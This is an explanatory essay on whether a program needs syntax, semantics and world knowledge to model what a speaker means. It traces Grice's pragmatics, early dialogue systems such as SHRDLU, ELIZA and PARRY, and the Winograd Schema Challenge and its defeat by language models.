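# Can a program without syntax or semantics model what a speaker knows and means?

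## The argument, and the kinds of knowledge a conversation draws on

People have held typed conversations with computer programs since the 1960s, and researchers have disagreed for nearly as long about what a program must know to hold one. Some think it needs the grammar of the language, the meanings of the words, facts about the world, and an idea of what the other party wants. Others point to programs that had almost none of this and still fooled people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have complicated the debate because they learn from text, without anyone writing a grammar or a dictionary into them. Researchers need experiments to find out whether these models learn the equivalent.

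A traveller at the information desk in a railway station says "The 6.15 to Vancouver?" and the clerk answers "Platform 6". Wilks and Catizone, in *Human-Computer Conversation*, report that a program from Toronto could manage this exchange in the clerk's place, and they point out that the traveller has uttered "just a noun phrase and not even a question". The example raises the question of how a clerk or a program gets from that phrase to a platform number.

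Understanding the traveller depends partly on syntax, the rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. In "the 6.15 to Vancouver", the phrase "to Vancouver" attaches to "the 6.15", so Vancouver is where the 6.15 is going. The same four words in another order ("Vancouver to the 6.15") would be no use to a clerk. The traveller's words also contain no verb, so under the rules of syntax they don't form a sentence.

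Semantics is what words and sentences mean, including what would make a sentence true. "The" signals one particular thing, "6.15" gives a time and "to" marks a destination, so the phrase picks out whatever leaves for Vancouver at 6.15. The phrase is neither true nor false, and its meaning doesn't include a train, a platform or a wish to find something out.

A listener infers that a train is meant by using world knowledge, the facts about things, people and events that help interpret an utterance. Things that leave a railway station at 6.15 are generally trains. Trains leave from platforms, and a passenger who waits on the wrong platform misses the train.

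The rest is pragmatics, which covers how speakers use sentences in context to convey things, often more than the words alone mean. The clerk assumes that the traveller has come to the desk because she wants something. She evidently knows the time and the destination, since she has just given both, but if she is about to catch that train she might still need to know the platform. If she said the same four words at a ticket window, she would be asking for a ticket, and if she called them to a guard through the door of a waiting train, she would be asking whether it was the right one. The grammar and word meanings are the same in all three cases.

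The division into syntax, semantics and pragmatics goes back to the American philosopher Charles Morris and became standard in linguistics, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Charles Morris*. *Foundations of the Theory of Signs* (Morris, 1938) begins with a single process involving a sign, the thing the sign applies to, and an interpreter who takes account of that thing because of the sign. Morris's three divisions, which do not include world knowledge, are semantics, the study of how signs relate to the objects they apply to; pragmatics, the study of how signs relate to their interpreters; and syntax (he wrote "syntactics"), the study of how signs relate formally to one another.

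Morris described three relations that a theorist can abstract from one process and study separately. This is a weaker claim than saying they form a stack of layers, with syntax at the bottom and pragmatics on top. Morris also allowed for signs that belong to no system, such as an isolated signalling device, which has an object and an interpreter but no syntax.

### What a speaker means

Most modern work on pragmatics descends from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who separated what a sentence means from what a speaker means by uttering it. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of a man standing beside a car that will not move. He tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The sentence means only that the garage is there, but the passer-by means that the driver can probably get petrol from it.

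Speaker meaning, in Grice's sense, is what a speaker intends to get across by having the listener recognise that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) breaks the original account into three intentions. In the garage example, the passer-by intends the driver to believe that he can get petrol there, to recognise that intention, and to have this recognition as part of his reason for the belief. The third condition excludes many cases. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and no doubt intends her to recognise that intention. Grice denied that Herod thereby *means* that John is dead, because Salome can see the head for herself.

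The passer-by implied that the garage was open without saying so. What a speaker conveys in this way, leaving the listener to infer it, is an implicature. Grice's explanation starts from his Cooperative Principle, that participants expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. More specific maxims under this principle are to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. A remark about a shut garage would be irrelevant to a man without petrol. The driver has no reason to think the passer-by is being unhelpful, so he concludes that the passer-by thinks the garage is open, or at least may be. The passer-by could cancel the implicature without contradicting himself by adding that he doesn't know whether the garage is open. "Platform 6" works the same way. A clerk who knew that the 6.15 was not running would mislead the traveller with that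 reply, even if the timetable did assign the train to platform 6.

Grice also listed what a hearer relies on to work out an implicature:

- the conventional meaning of the words, together with what they refer to
- the Cooperative Principle and its maxims
- the context of the utterance
- background knowledge
- the fact, or the assumption, that both parties have all of this available and that both know or assume they do

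The last item is close to what philosophers and linguists now call common ground, which is what the partners in a conversation take each other to know and accept. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to the lectures from which Grice's essay comes. Two people can share information without its being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one email addressed to both, it becomes common ground between them.

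Theorists disagree about how much common ground demands of a partner. Some define it as mutual belief and stop after three levels (both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and both believe that in turn). Others allow infinitely many levels, and critics object that nobody has infinitely many beliefs. Another school defines common ground in terms of norms instead of mental states. The choice affects what one can ask of a program, because anyone who requires mutual belief must first decide whether the program has beliefs.

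### Three terms for talking about machines

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, through perception, action or some other route. It is distinct from common ground. The clerk has presumably seen platform 6, but he can refer to Vancouver even if he has never seen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) includes the causal and historical chains that connect a speaker to the wider world among the facts relevant to what a proper name refers to. So some grounding is second-hand even for people, and a program that has only received text would have only that kind, if it has any.

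The Turing test is a blind text conversation after which a judge says which partner is human. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague. A program passes if judges call it human about as often as they do the people they compare it with.

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the task as predicting the next element of a sequence from what came before it. Given the first t − 1 words, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for word t, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole text:

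P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To write, the program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text, and predicts again. After "The 6.15 to Vancouver leaves from platform", a decent model will put most of its probability on small numbers, but it needs information about the station to put it on the right one. The definition specifies what the network learns to do, but not what it must contain to do that well.

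### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case against a program without syntax or semantics goes like this:

1. A partner in conversation has to work out what the other speaker means.
2. Working out what a speaker means requires knowing what the speaker's words mean.
3. Knowing what the words mean requires semantics, and it requires syntax to show how the words fit together.
4. Working out what a speaker means also requires a picture of the speaker and of the world under discussion, and that picture has to connect to real people and things.
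5. So a program without syntax and semantics cannot model what a speaker knows and means.
6. So such a program cannot be a partner in conversation.

Grice's list gives this real support. Word meaning comes first on it, and background knowledge and shared assumptions follow. The argument also has current defenders. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that conversation depends on common ground, that common ground is part of each person's model of the world, and that language models have neither. (Worden gets there by reasoning about how people converse, not by testing models.)

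The requirement of a picture connected to real things matters only for a program that has syntax and semantics, since the earlier steps have already ruled out a program without them. A critic can grant a language model full command of grammar and still object that its words connect to nothing. The conclusion about what a speaker *knows* also goes further than the steps support. A station's computer could log which announcements a traveller has heard without analysing a word she says. Within a conversation, though, most of the evidence about what someone knows comes from their words, so the steps support the conclusion better there than this example suggests.

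There are three places to push back.

One can accept every step of the argument but deny that it applies to language models, since it covers only programs without syntax and semantics. A trained network may have rules even though no programmer wrote them, and it may likewise have a picture of the speaker and the world. Only evidence about particular models can settle whether they do.

One can deny that the program needs syntax or semantics, since speakers can mean things without using words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Grice's account with an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at night to let you know that yours are off. You work out what she means without parsing a sentence. So knowing what words mean is necessary only where the speaker uses them, though that covers nearly all conversation. Syntax seems easier to do without than semantics. Worden, who mostly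 agrees with the argument, holds that conversation does not require productive syntax, the kind that builds endless new sentences, and notes that people learn to use single words to specific effect before they can combine them. If the argument required only semantics, it would be nearly as strong and would still rule out a program that only matches patterns.

A deeper doubt is whether Grice was describing how people actually understand each other. He allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively, and required only that an argument could replace the intuition. The argument shows how a hearer could justify the conclusion, but people mostly understand each other at once, with no sense of having reasoned. If the steps are reconstructed afterwards, a program that reaches the same interpretations by a quite different route has not obviously missed anything. Wilks and Catizone's favourite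 case is PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient. It analysed no grammar, yet many of its users refused to believe it was a computer.

Finally, one can deny that success in conversation proves anything. This is a dispute about evidence more than about any one step of the argument, and it helps both sides. A defender of the argument can say that PARRY is no counterexample, because the people who took it for a patient supplied the understanding themselves. But by the same reasoning, fluent conversation cannot show that a language model understands its users.

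### Three standards of success

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "partner", which can set at least three different standards.

The lowest is acceptance, which means that people treat the program as someone to talk to or take it for a person. The Turing test measures a demanding form of acceptance, and its results reflect the judges as well as the program.

To model a speaker, a program must also represent what its partner knows, believes and wants, and that representation must affect its replies. Wilks and Catizone assume that a communicating agent must model its partner's internal states as best it can, and they add that storing features such as the partner's age is not enough. The clerk models the traveller in this way when he answers with a platform because he thinks the traveller already knows the time.

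On Grice's account, meaning something by one's own words requires intentions that the speaker intends the listener to recognize. A program could in principle represent a traveller's wants accurately and print "Platform 6" because of that representation, without intending anything.

Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. A program can win acceptance without modelling anyone, and a program that models its users well may have such a limited vocabulary that nobody would mistake it for a person. A driver who flashes her headlights means something by it, though she is hardly a partner in conversation.

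People who hold the four views below often apply different standards. Some think a conversational partner needs grammar, meaning and world knowledge together. They require a program to model the speaker, and they accept something close to the numbered argument. Admirers of PARRY care most about robust performance with real users, and think a program can achieve it with stored patterns and something to say. Critics of symbol handling care about meaning, and deny that any amount of rule-governed work on symbols constitutes it. Others think a network can learn syntax, semantics and a usable picture of the world and its speakers from text, by learning to predict what people write.

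## The view that a partner needs grammar, meaning and world knowledge together

The case for needing grammar, meaning and world knowledge together came partly from the failure of early machine translation. In the 1950s researchers expected to translate by looking up each word in a dictionary and rearranging the words to suit the other language. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, shows why this fails with two sentences, "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river". They look grammatically alike, but a translator into Japanese has to treat the cook as the buyer and the river as a place, which people can do because they know that rivers don't buy fish.

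Nobody could give a program everything that people know, so Winograd gave his program a small world to talk about. SHRDLU, which he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, controlled a simulated robot arm above a table with a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids. A person typed commands, questions and statements in ordinary English. The program typed its answers and moved the blocks on a television screen, usually taking 10 to 15 seconds per sentence. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* divides SHRDLU into a parser with a large grammar of English, a collection of routines for working out meanings, and a reasoning program that made plans and drew conclusions. Winograd put most of the design effort into getting these parts to work together.

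### One command in SHRDLU

Suppose someone types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The grammar allows two groupings. Either a pyramid that is standing on a block has to go into the box, or a pyramid has to go onto a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU chose between them like this:

1. The parser reads "put" as the verb of a command and looks for a noun group, the phrase that names the thing to put somewhere. Its first candidate is "the blue pyramid on the block".
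2. Before it reads any further, a meaning routine turns that phrase into a small search program. In effect this reads: find an X that is a pyramid and is blue, and a Y that is a block, such that Y supports X.
3. Because the phrase begins with "the", the routine assumes that the speaker has a particular object in mind, and it runs the search. The program keeps a database of what is currently true on the table, in entries such as (IS B1 BLOCK) and (SUPPORT B1 B2). The search finds no blue pyramid on a block.
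4. The parser goes back and tries the shorter phrase "the blue pyramid", which does match something. It then takes "on the block in the box" as a single phrase that gives the destination.
5. The reasoning program treats the command as a goal and splits it into smaller goals until each is a movement the arm can make. To grasp one object while holding another, for instance, it must first get rid of the one in its hand, so it looks for an empty place on the table and moves the hand there.

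If a blue pyramid had been on a block, the first grouping would have succeeded, so the right parse depended on where the pyramids were. A different program might parse the whole sentence first, keep both groupings, and let the reasoning program pick one at the end, but it would still need information about the table to choose between them.

The program also used its nested goals to explain why it had done something, by looking up the goal one level above. In Winograd's sample conversation, the user keeps asking why. The program answers that it acted to get rid of an object, then to clear off a cube, then to build a stack, and finally "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO".

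SHRDLU even had the beginnings of a model of its user. Early in the conversation, it rejected "grasp the pyramid" because there were three pyramids and it could not determine which one the user meant. A little later, after mentioning the blue pyramid itself, it accepted "the pyramid" as referring to that one. When considering a possible reading of a question, it could check whether the user's earlier sentences already contained the answer. If they did, it assumed that the user probably meant something else. This check relied on a record of what the user had said and the assumption that people ask questions to learn what they don't know. Winograd calls the resulting model of the user "very primitive", and it is, but it represents something about what the speaker knows and changes the reply.

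### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Pronouns provide good evidence that the different kinds of knowledge have to meet. Grammar does some of the work. In "Arthur wants to see him", the word "him" can't be Arthur, or the speaker would have said "himself". But a sentence from Winograd's 1972 thesis defeats any grammar:

*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.*

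Most readers take "they" to be the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" the demonstrators, although the sentence structure stays the same. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, spell out the knowledge that readers presumably use. A council that fears a demonstration will turn violent has a reason to refuse a permit, whereas the demonstrators' own fear of violence would rarely be a reason. A council also has a reason to refuse demonstrators who advocate violence, but not if the councilmen are the ones advocating it. Stereotypes about councils and protesters probably help too.

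(SHRDLU could not have resolved the sentence itself. Its world had no councils in it.)

World knowledge does not always overrule grammar. Kocijan and colleagues also discuss a reworded version of the example, "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take "they" in this version to mean the demonstrators, even though their knowledge of councils and permits hasn't changed and this reading makes less sense. A reader with only world knowledge would therefore misread this version, but that knowledge is still needed to interpret the original, because grammar alone doesn't settle who "they" are.

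Sometimes the meaning of a pronoun depends on the speaker's purpose. If someone says "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke", "it" is probably the bottle. If the speaker had just asked for the tool box, "it" would be the table. If the speaker had just asked for furniture polish, "it" would be the bottle again, because people are more likely to polish a table covered in Coke than a broken one. Winograd says the listener assumes that the sentence about the Coke explains the request. He admits that SHRDLU did almost none of this kind of reasoning.

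### Bolts and trains

Two later programs dealt with what the other person was trying to do. Barbara Grosz's program discussed the assembly of a water pump. As Wilks and Catizone describe it, a user could type "Attach the platform to the pump" and the program could reply "Where are the bolts?", although nobody had mentioned bolts. It could find from a stored description of the job that this kind of assembly needs them.

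The same description helped the program to follow the conversation. Deutsch (1975), in *Establishing Context in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, reports that conversations about a task are structured much like the task itself. A program can therefore divide its knowledge into spaces, one for each subtask, and search first in the space for the subtask under discussion. A pump may have dozens of bolts, but while the speakers are discussing how to attach the platform, "the bolts" are the ones that hold the platform on. Grosz (1977), in *The Representation and Use Of Focus In Dialogue Understanding*, claims more generally that what people understand depends heavily on what they are attending to, and that a program needs some equivalent of this attention.

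James Allen and Raymond Perrault's Toronto train program had to work out its users' task by inferring, from what they said, the plan they already had in mind. For "The 6.15 to Vancouver?", the inference begins roughly like this. People who ask about trains at a station mostly want either to catch one or to meet someone arriving on one. This train is leaving for Vancouver, so the traveller is not meeting it. Once the program has inferred that she wants to catch it, it can identify the platform number as something she still needs to know, as the clerk did.

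This is modelling a speaker on a small scale, and it depends on her exact words. If she had said "The 6.15 *from* Vancouver?", she would probably be meeting someone, and a clerk might tell her the train was running late. A program that ignored the preposition would infer the wrong plan, even if its later reasoning about that plan was sound.

### Why implicature depends on what was said

The same thing happens with implicature, which gives the view an argument that doesn't depend on any particular program. On Grice's account, the hearer starts from what the speaker said and asks why a cooperative person would say it. If the hearer is wrong about what the speaker said, the conclusion will be wrong too, however good the reasoning.

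Take a teacher who reports on an exam with the words "not all passed". A parent who hears this will usually conclude that some of the class did pass. If nobody had, "none passed" would have been just as easy to say and more informative, so the teacher presumably avoided it because it was false. Now suppose that the teacher says "all did not pass" and means that everyone failed. There is no stronger statement left for the teacher to have avoided, and the parent can't infer that anyone passed. A program that merely registers "all", "not" and some form of "pass" receives the same input in both cases. If it goes on to compute the implicature, it will conclude that some pupils passed when the teacher has just said that none did. (English speakers also use "all did not pass" to mean "not all passed", so a good listener needs the context as well as the grammar.)

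Winograd uses "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" to show that word order carries information that the words themselves do not. Word order also affects what a speaker conveys. A neighbour who tells a dog's owner that the dog bit a man may be warning her to expect a complaint, but if the neighbour says that the man bit the dog, the owner has reason to complain herself.

The argument is sound, but it concerns what information a program needs rather than how the program should be built. To work out what the neighbour means, a program must distinguish the biter from the bitten, but nothing in the argument requires a separate parser or rules written by a programmer. The argument also leaves open how often grammatical detail matters. Winograd observes that people get a clear enough picture from the list "skid, crash, hospital", which has almost no syntax, and he concludes that a full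 parse is not a precondition for understanding the meaning. He places sentences like "Then the other one did the same thing to it" at the other extreme, because the individual words reveal very little and the reader needs the syntax to find out who did what.

The dependence runs in both directions. Until a reader has decided who "they" are, the councilmen sentence has no definite content that could be true or false. Deciding takes knowledge of the world, and perhaps also the assumption that the writer is offering a sensible reason. So what was said, which Grice takes as the starting point for reasoning about what a speaker means, is partly a product of that reasoning. This suits SHRDLU's design quite well, but it is awkward for the view that syntax, semantics and pragmatics are separate stages that run in a fixed order.

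### Schank's dissent

Roger Schank, who led a research group at Stanford, shared Winograd's belief in meaning and world knowledge but thought a program could largely understand language with little separate syntax. His theory, conceptual dependency, treats a word as a pointer to a larger structure that the listener tries to fill in. "Give", for instance, points to a transfer of possession, with slots for who gives, who receives, and what changes hands. Winograd illustrates the theory with "Sam grew corn". This looks like "Sam hit the ball", but the corn grew, not Sam. The underlying structure records that Sam did something unspecified that caused the corn to grow, so the program looks for what he did.

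MARGIE, a program by Schank's students, used such structures to paraphrase sentences and draw inferences from them. Given a sentence saying that John had killed Mary by choking her, it produced "John strangled Mary" along with much clumsier paraphrases about Mary being unable to inhale. It inferred that Mary was sick from a sentence saying that John gave her some aspirin. Such inferences are good guesses about what has happened to Mary rather than about what the speaker meant by mentioning it, so they are not implicatures in Grice's sense.

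Scripts extended the idea from single events to familiar sequences. The psychologist Robert Abelson had used them to describe how a person with a fixed political ideology fits each new event into a story about Communist plots. In Schank's hands a script became a stored outline of an ordinary situation. In a restaurant the customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If a story says that a man ordered a hamburger and left a large tip, a program with the restaurant script can add that he probably ate the hamburger. (John Searle later used Schank's programs as the target of his argument that handling symbols is never understanding.)

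Schank's approach was only a partial dissent, since it demotes syntax to one clue among several for filling slots but doesn't remove it. To put John in the giver's slot and Mary in the receiver's, a program must still distinguish "John gave Mary a book" from "Mary gave John a book". His programs were arguably worse than Grosz's and Allen's at modelling speakers. Wilks and Catizone class them as driven by scripts, with no models of individuals. A script describes what customers in general do but has no place for what a particular customer knows or has misunderstood, which is what Grosz's and Allen's programs tried to identify.

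### The cost

All of this severely limited how much language the programs could handle. Wilks and Catizone credit SHRDLU, Grosz's program and the Toronto program with vocabularies of a few dozen words at most. *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the A.I. Paradigm* (Wilks, 1976) gives SHRDLU about 175, so their figure is too low for that program, but 175 words is still a tiny vocabulary. None of the builders opened these programs to the public, and one word out of place could leave them unable to understand anything. PARRY, by contrast, kept conversations going with thousands of users. Winograd himself described this "brittleness" as common in computer systems. The program fails completely on a sentence that differs only slightly from what it expects, whereas a human listener would adapt.

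The programs were also shallower than they looked. SHRDLU defines "pick up" as a procedure that begins by grasping an object and raising the hand. Wilks (1974) objects in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* that this doesn't help with "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". He calls the procedure an example of how to use the verb, not its meaning. SHRDLU also avoided one of the main problems that had brought down machine translation, which is that most words have several senses. A "block" in SHRDLU could never be an obstruction or a mental inhibition. Wilks found only one clear case of an ambiguous word in the whole system, the verb "contain", which works differently for a box that contains a block and a stack that contains one.

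Widening the world a program could talk about meant writing out more knowledge by hand, which was slow. *Interpreting Natural-Language Utterances In Dialogs About Tasks* (Robinson, Appelt and colleagues, 1980) reports on three years of research into what a program needs to know for conversations about one kind of task, mechanical assembly. Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU by 1974 and begun again on different principles.

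These failures may not count against the view. Despite his criticisms, Wilks thought SHRDLU had shown that a working program could combine knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, and he noted that few earlier AI programs could assign any structure to a reasonably complex sentence. A defender can add that the view only claimed this knowledge was necessary, not that it would be easy to supply, and that the programs broke because they had too little of it. That reply is fair, but it could explain away any failure, so the view still needed a test that could show it was wrong.

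### Levesque's test

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each schema is a pair of sentences like Winograd's that differ by only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [small/large]". Examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random and ask what the pronoun refers to, which in this example means asking what is too small or too large.

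The two sentences in each pair differ by a word that changes the answer. Any trick that ignores this word, such as always choosing the most recently mentioned noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 per cent. Levesque excluded pairs that a program could solve from simple facts about which words go together. This rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text. People score around 95 per cent. Levesque thought the challenge a better test of understanding than the Turing test because it was easy to mark and hard to pass by bluffing.

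At first it looked safe. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, which used similar pronoun problems in 60 passages from books and the press. The best scored 58 per cent. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most of the others contained handwritten knowledge chosen to fit the published examples, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. SHRDLU had had the same problem more than forty years earlier.

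Language models then overcame the challenge in little more than a year. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. Kocijan and colleagues report a record of 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November.

A language model can attempt these sentences in a very simple way. Put each candidate in turn in place of the pronoun, and see which one makes the remaining words more probable:

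score(c) = Σ log P(wₜ | all earlier words, with c in place of the pronoun)

The sum covers the words after the candidate. For the trophy sentence, the model compares the probability of "is too large" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase", and picks the candidate with the higher score. Nobody has told the program anything about size or containers, so whatever it uses to choose, it learned from text. The 90 per cent result also required further training on sentences of the same kind.

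### Did the view fail, or only the test?

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, conclude that the test failed. It was natural for people and easy to mark, as its designers had hoped, but it did not measure common sense. In 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, the associations between words give the answer away. One asks which house Joe will be moving out of, now that he has sold his house and bought another. A web search in 2021 reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". When other researchers corrected for problems like this, and for lax marking and answers that were in the training text, the scores of the models they tested dropped significantly.

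Several people had predicted this. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, guessed that a smart graduate student could beat it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

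A larger replacement called WinoGrande, with about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers, was meant to be harder to exploit. People score 94 per cent on it, and GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent in 2023. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded more than a thousand of its sentences so that the missing name came at the end, without changing their meaning. Every model they tested did worse on the reworded sentences. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 per cent and the largest OPT model from 69 to 58 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Memorised test questions explained very little of the original scores.

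The drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the models were relying on wording, because the rewording also changed the scoring. The method measures the probability of the words after the name in the original sentences, but the probability of the name itself in the reworded ones, which depends partly on how common the name is. This may explain some of the drop. The models were also open ones from 2022 to 2024, far behind the best of 2026.

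Defenders of the view can no longer claim that somebody has to write the grammar and the facts into the program. The systems that solved the schemas had no handwritten grammar or store of facts, and in 2016 the systems with handwritten facts failed to solve them. Kocijan and colleagues now say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must resolve a pronoun the way people do.

But the weaker claim that a partner needs the knowledge, wherever it comes from, may well still hold. A language model that picks the trophy because it has learned something about how objects fit into containers has the world knowledge that Winograd said it needed. If it relies instead on which words tend to follow which, Levesque was wrong about what his sentences require, and a user could still expose the gap by asking what would happen with a bigger suitcase. Either kind of model could score 90 per cent. Kocijan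 and colleagues suggest questioning a system interactively or asking for free-form answers, although such answers are much harder to mark.

The schemas are also a poor test of the view's claims about the speaker. Only one in the original collection depends on what somebody knows about another person's beliefs, and none involves a partner whose wants or knowledge could change the answer.

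## The view that a partner can be built without them: ELIZA and PARRY

The programs that Winograd, Grosz and Allen built could reason about blocks, bolts and trains, but a stranger could make any of them fail with an unexpected word. Other programmers wanted a program that would keep talking to anyone, and they gave it only the little knowledge that this seemed to require. The best-known results are ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, and PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford developed from about 1970.

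### One rule in ELIZA

In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum hoped to dispel the program's magic by explaining how it worked. Each conversation follows a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. Weizenbaum kept the scripts separate from the program, so it could converse in Welsh or German once someone had written the rules. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly rephrases a patient's remarks as questions.

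Suppose a user types "You are very helpful":

1. The program reads from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. (The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50.) It finds "you".
2. As it reads, it swaps the first and second persons. "You" becomes "I", which leaves "I are very helpful".
3. The keyword has a list of templates. The program tries (0 I remind you of 0), in which 0 stands for any number of words, and this doesn't fit.
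4. It tries (0 I are 0), which does fit, and cuts the sentence into four pieces. These are an empty piece, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
5. This template has its own list of replies. The program takes (What makes you think I am 4), puts the fourth piece in place of the 4, and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".
6. It records that it has used this reply, so the next sentence of the same form will get a different one.

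None of these steps depends on what "very helpful" means, so a user who types "You are blah" can get the reply "What makes you think I am blah".

Longuet-Higgins, in *Seventh Lecture. To Mind via Semantics*, counts syntax among ELIZA's strong points, because the program could tell questions from statements, pick out noun phrases and switch between "I" and "you". That seems generous, since the program swapped one word for another and relied on the script's author to have foreseen the result. Where the author hadn't, the replies were ungrammatical. Rapp (1990), in *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test*, reproduces part of a conversation from the early 1970s in which ELIZA's DOCTOR answers PARRY's "I don't get you" with "Do you wish you did get I?"

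The script did contain some pragmatics. Keywords have ranks, and in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" outranks "I", so the program can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum ranked the words this way because people who say "everybody" or "always" very often have one person or event in mind. This is a sensible guess about what speakers mean beyond what they say, but Weizenbaum made it before the conversation started, and the program had only the rank he gave each keyword.

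When the program finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies" when asked what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. ELIZA's next question is whether this has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program found no keyword in "Bullies", so it used a sentence containing the word "my" that it had saved from near the start of the conversation, though the resulting question looks like an insight.

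### The user's contribution

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum explains ELIZA's success mostly by what the person at the typewriter assumes. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world, so a programmer who chooses it doesn't have to store any facts about boats. Weizenbaum stresses that speakers themselves supply the background knowledge, insight and reasoning they attribute to their partner.

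In Grice's terms, the user does the pragmatic reasoning for both sides of the conversation. The user assumes that the reply is cooperative and looks for a reading that makes it relevant, as the driver did with the remark about the garage. But the passer-by meant the driver to work out what the remark implied, while the program may have meant nothing by its reply.

People do not keep this up indefinitely. Weizenbaum told his subjects to keep pretending that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and he found that ELIZA's replies quickly got worse when they stopped. Longuet-Higgins tells of a salesman who reached ELIZA by mistake and thought he was typing to a professor. He asked if he could use the computer that morning, and ELIZA asked why he wanted to know. After several more exchanges like this, he typed "This is ridiculous", and ELIZA asked what he meant. He ended by asking the professor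 to telephone him, so he still thought ELIZA was a person.

Nor does the user have to be deceived. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. (As Stephen Smoliar remarked in answer to Rapp, she might have wanted to be alone to talk to her cat, too.)

Weizenbaum knew that ELIZA had no real model of its user. He wrote in 1966 that the crucial test of understanding is whether somebody can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, and ELIZA discarded almost everything it was told. He hoped that a later version would gradually build a model of the person it was talking to. If a man said that he wasn't married and later mentioned his wife, that version would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. Weizenbaum also came to think that DOCTOR should not conceal its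 misunderstandings, and he wrote a script that exposed them. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle, and after the user said no, whether it should treat it as a sphere. A keyword-matching program therefore doesn't have to bluff, and DOCTOR could do so easily because it played a psychiatrist.

### How PARRY found a reply

Whereas ELIZA plays a therapist, Colby's program PARRY plays a hospital patient who believes that gangsters are after him. PARRY embodies a theory of paranoia. According to *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974), a paranoid person scans what others say for signs of his own inadequacy. Accepting such a sign would humiliate him, so he blames other people instead.

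The interviewer could type anything, and PARRY had to find something in it to respond to. Colby's draft chapter *Language-Recognition Processes for Understanding Dialogues in Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1974) explains that he did without a parser because a parser may stop when it meets a word that is not in its dictionary. His group had counted only 721 different words in 53 typed interviews. A few thousand words would therefore cover most of what psychiatrists say, as long as the program could carry on after an unfamiliar one.

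PARRY first guessed from the opening words and punctuation whether the input was a question, a command or a statement, and did little other analysis of sentence structure. It then looked for content words and skipped articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, unless they belonged to a stored group such as "for a living", which it treated as "work". It also skipped anything it did not recognise. It reduced "Well now perhaps you can tell me something about your family" to a request to talk about the family. PARRY compared what was left with its stored patterns, of which Wilks and Catizone count about 6,000, and accepted an approximate match if it couldn't find an exact one.

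PARRY used context to resolve some of the remaining ambiguities. After a statement about the hospital, it kept a list of likely follow-up questions, so it interpreted "Where?" on its own as "Where is the hospital?" If the conversation was about the Mafia and PARRY's level of fear was high, it interpreted "bug" as a hidden microphone rather than an insect.

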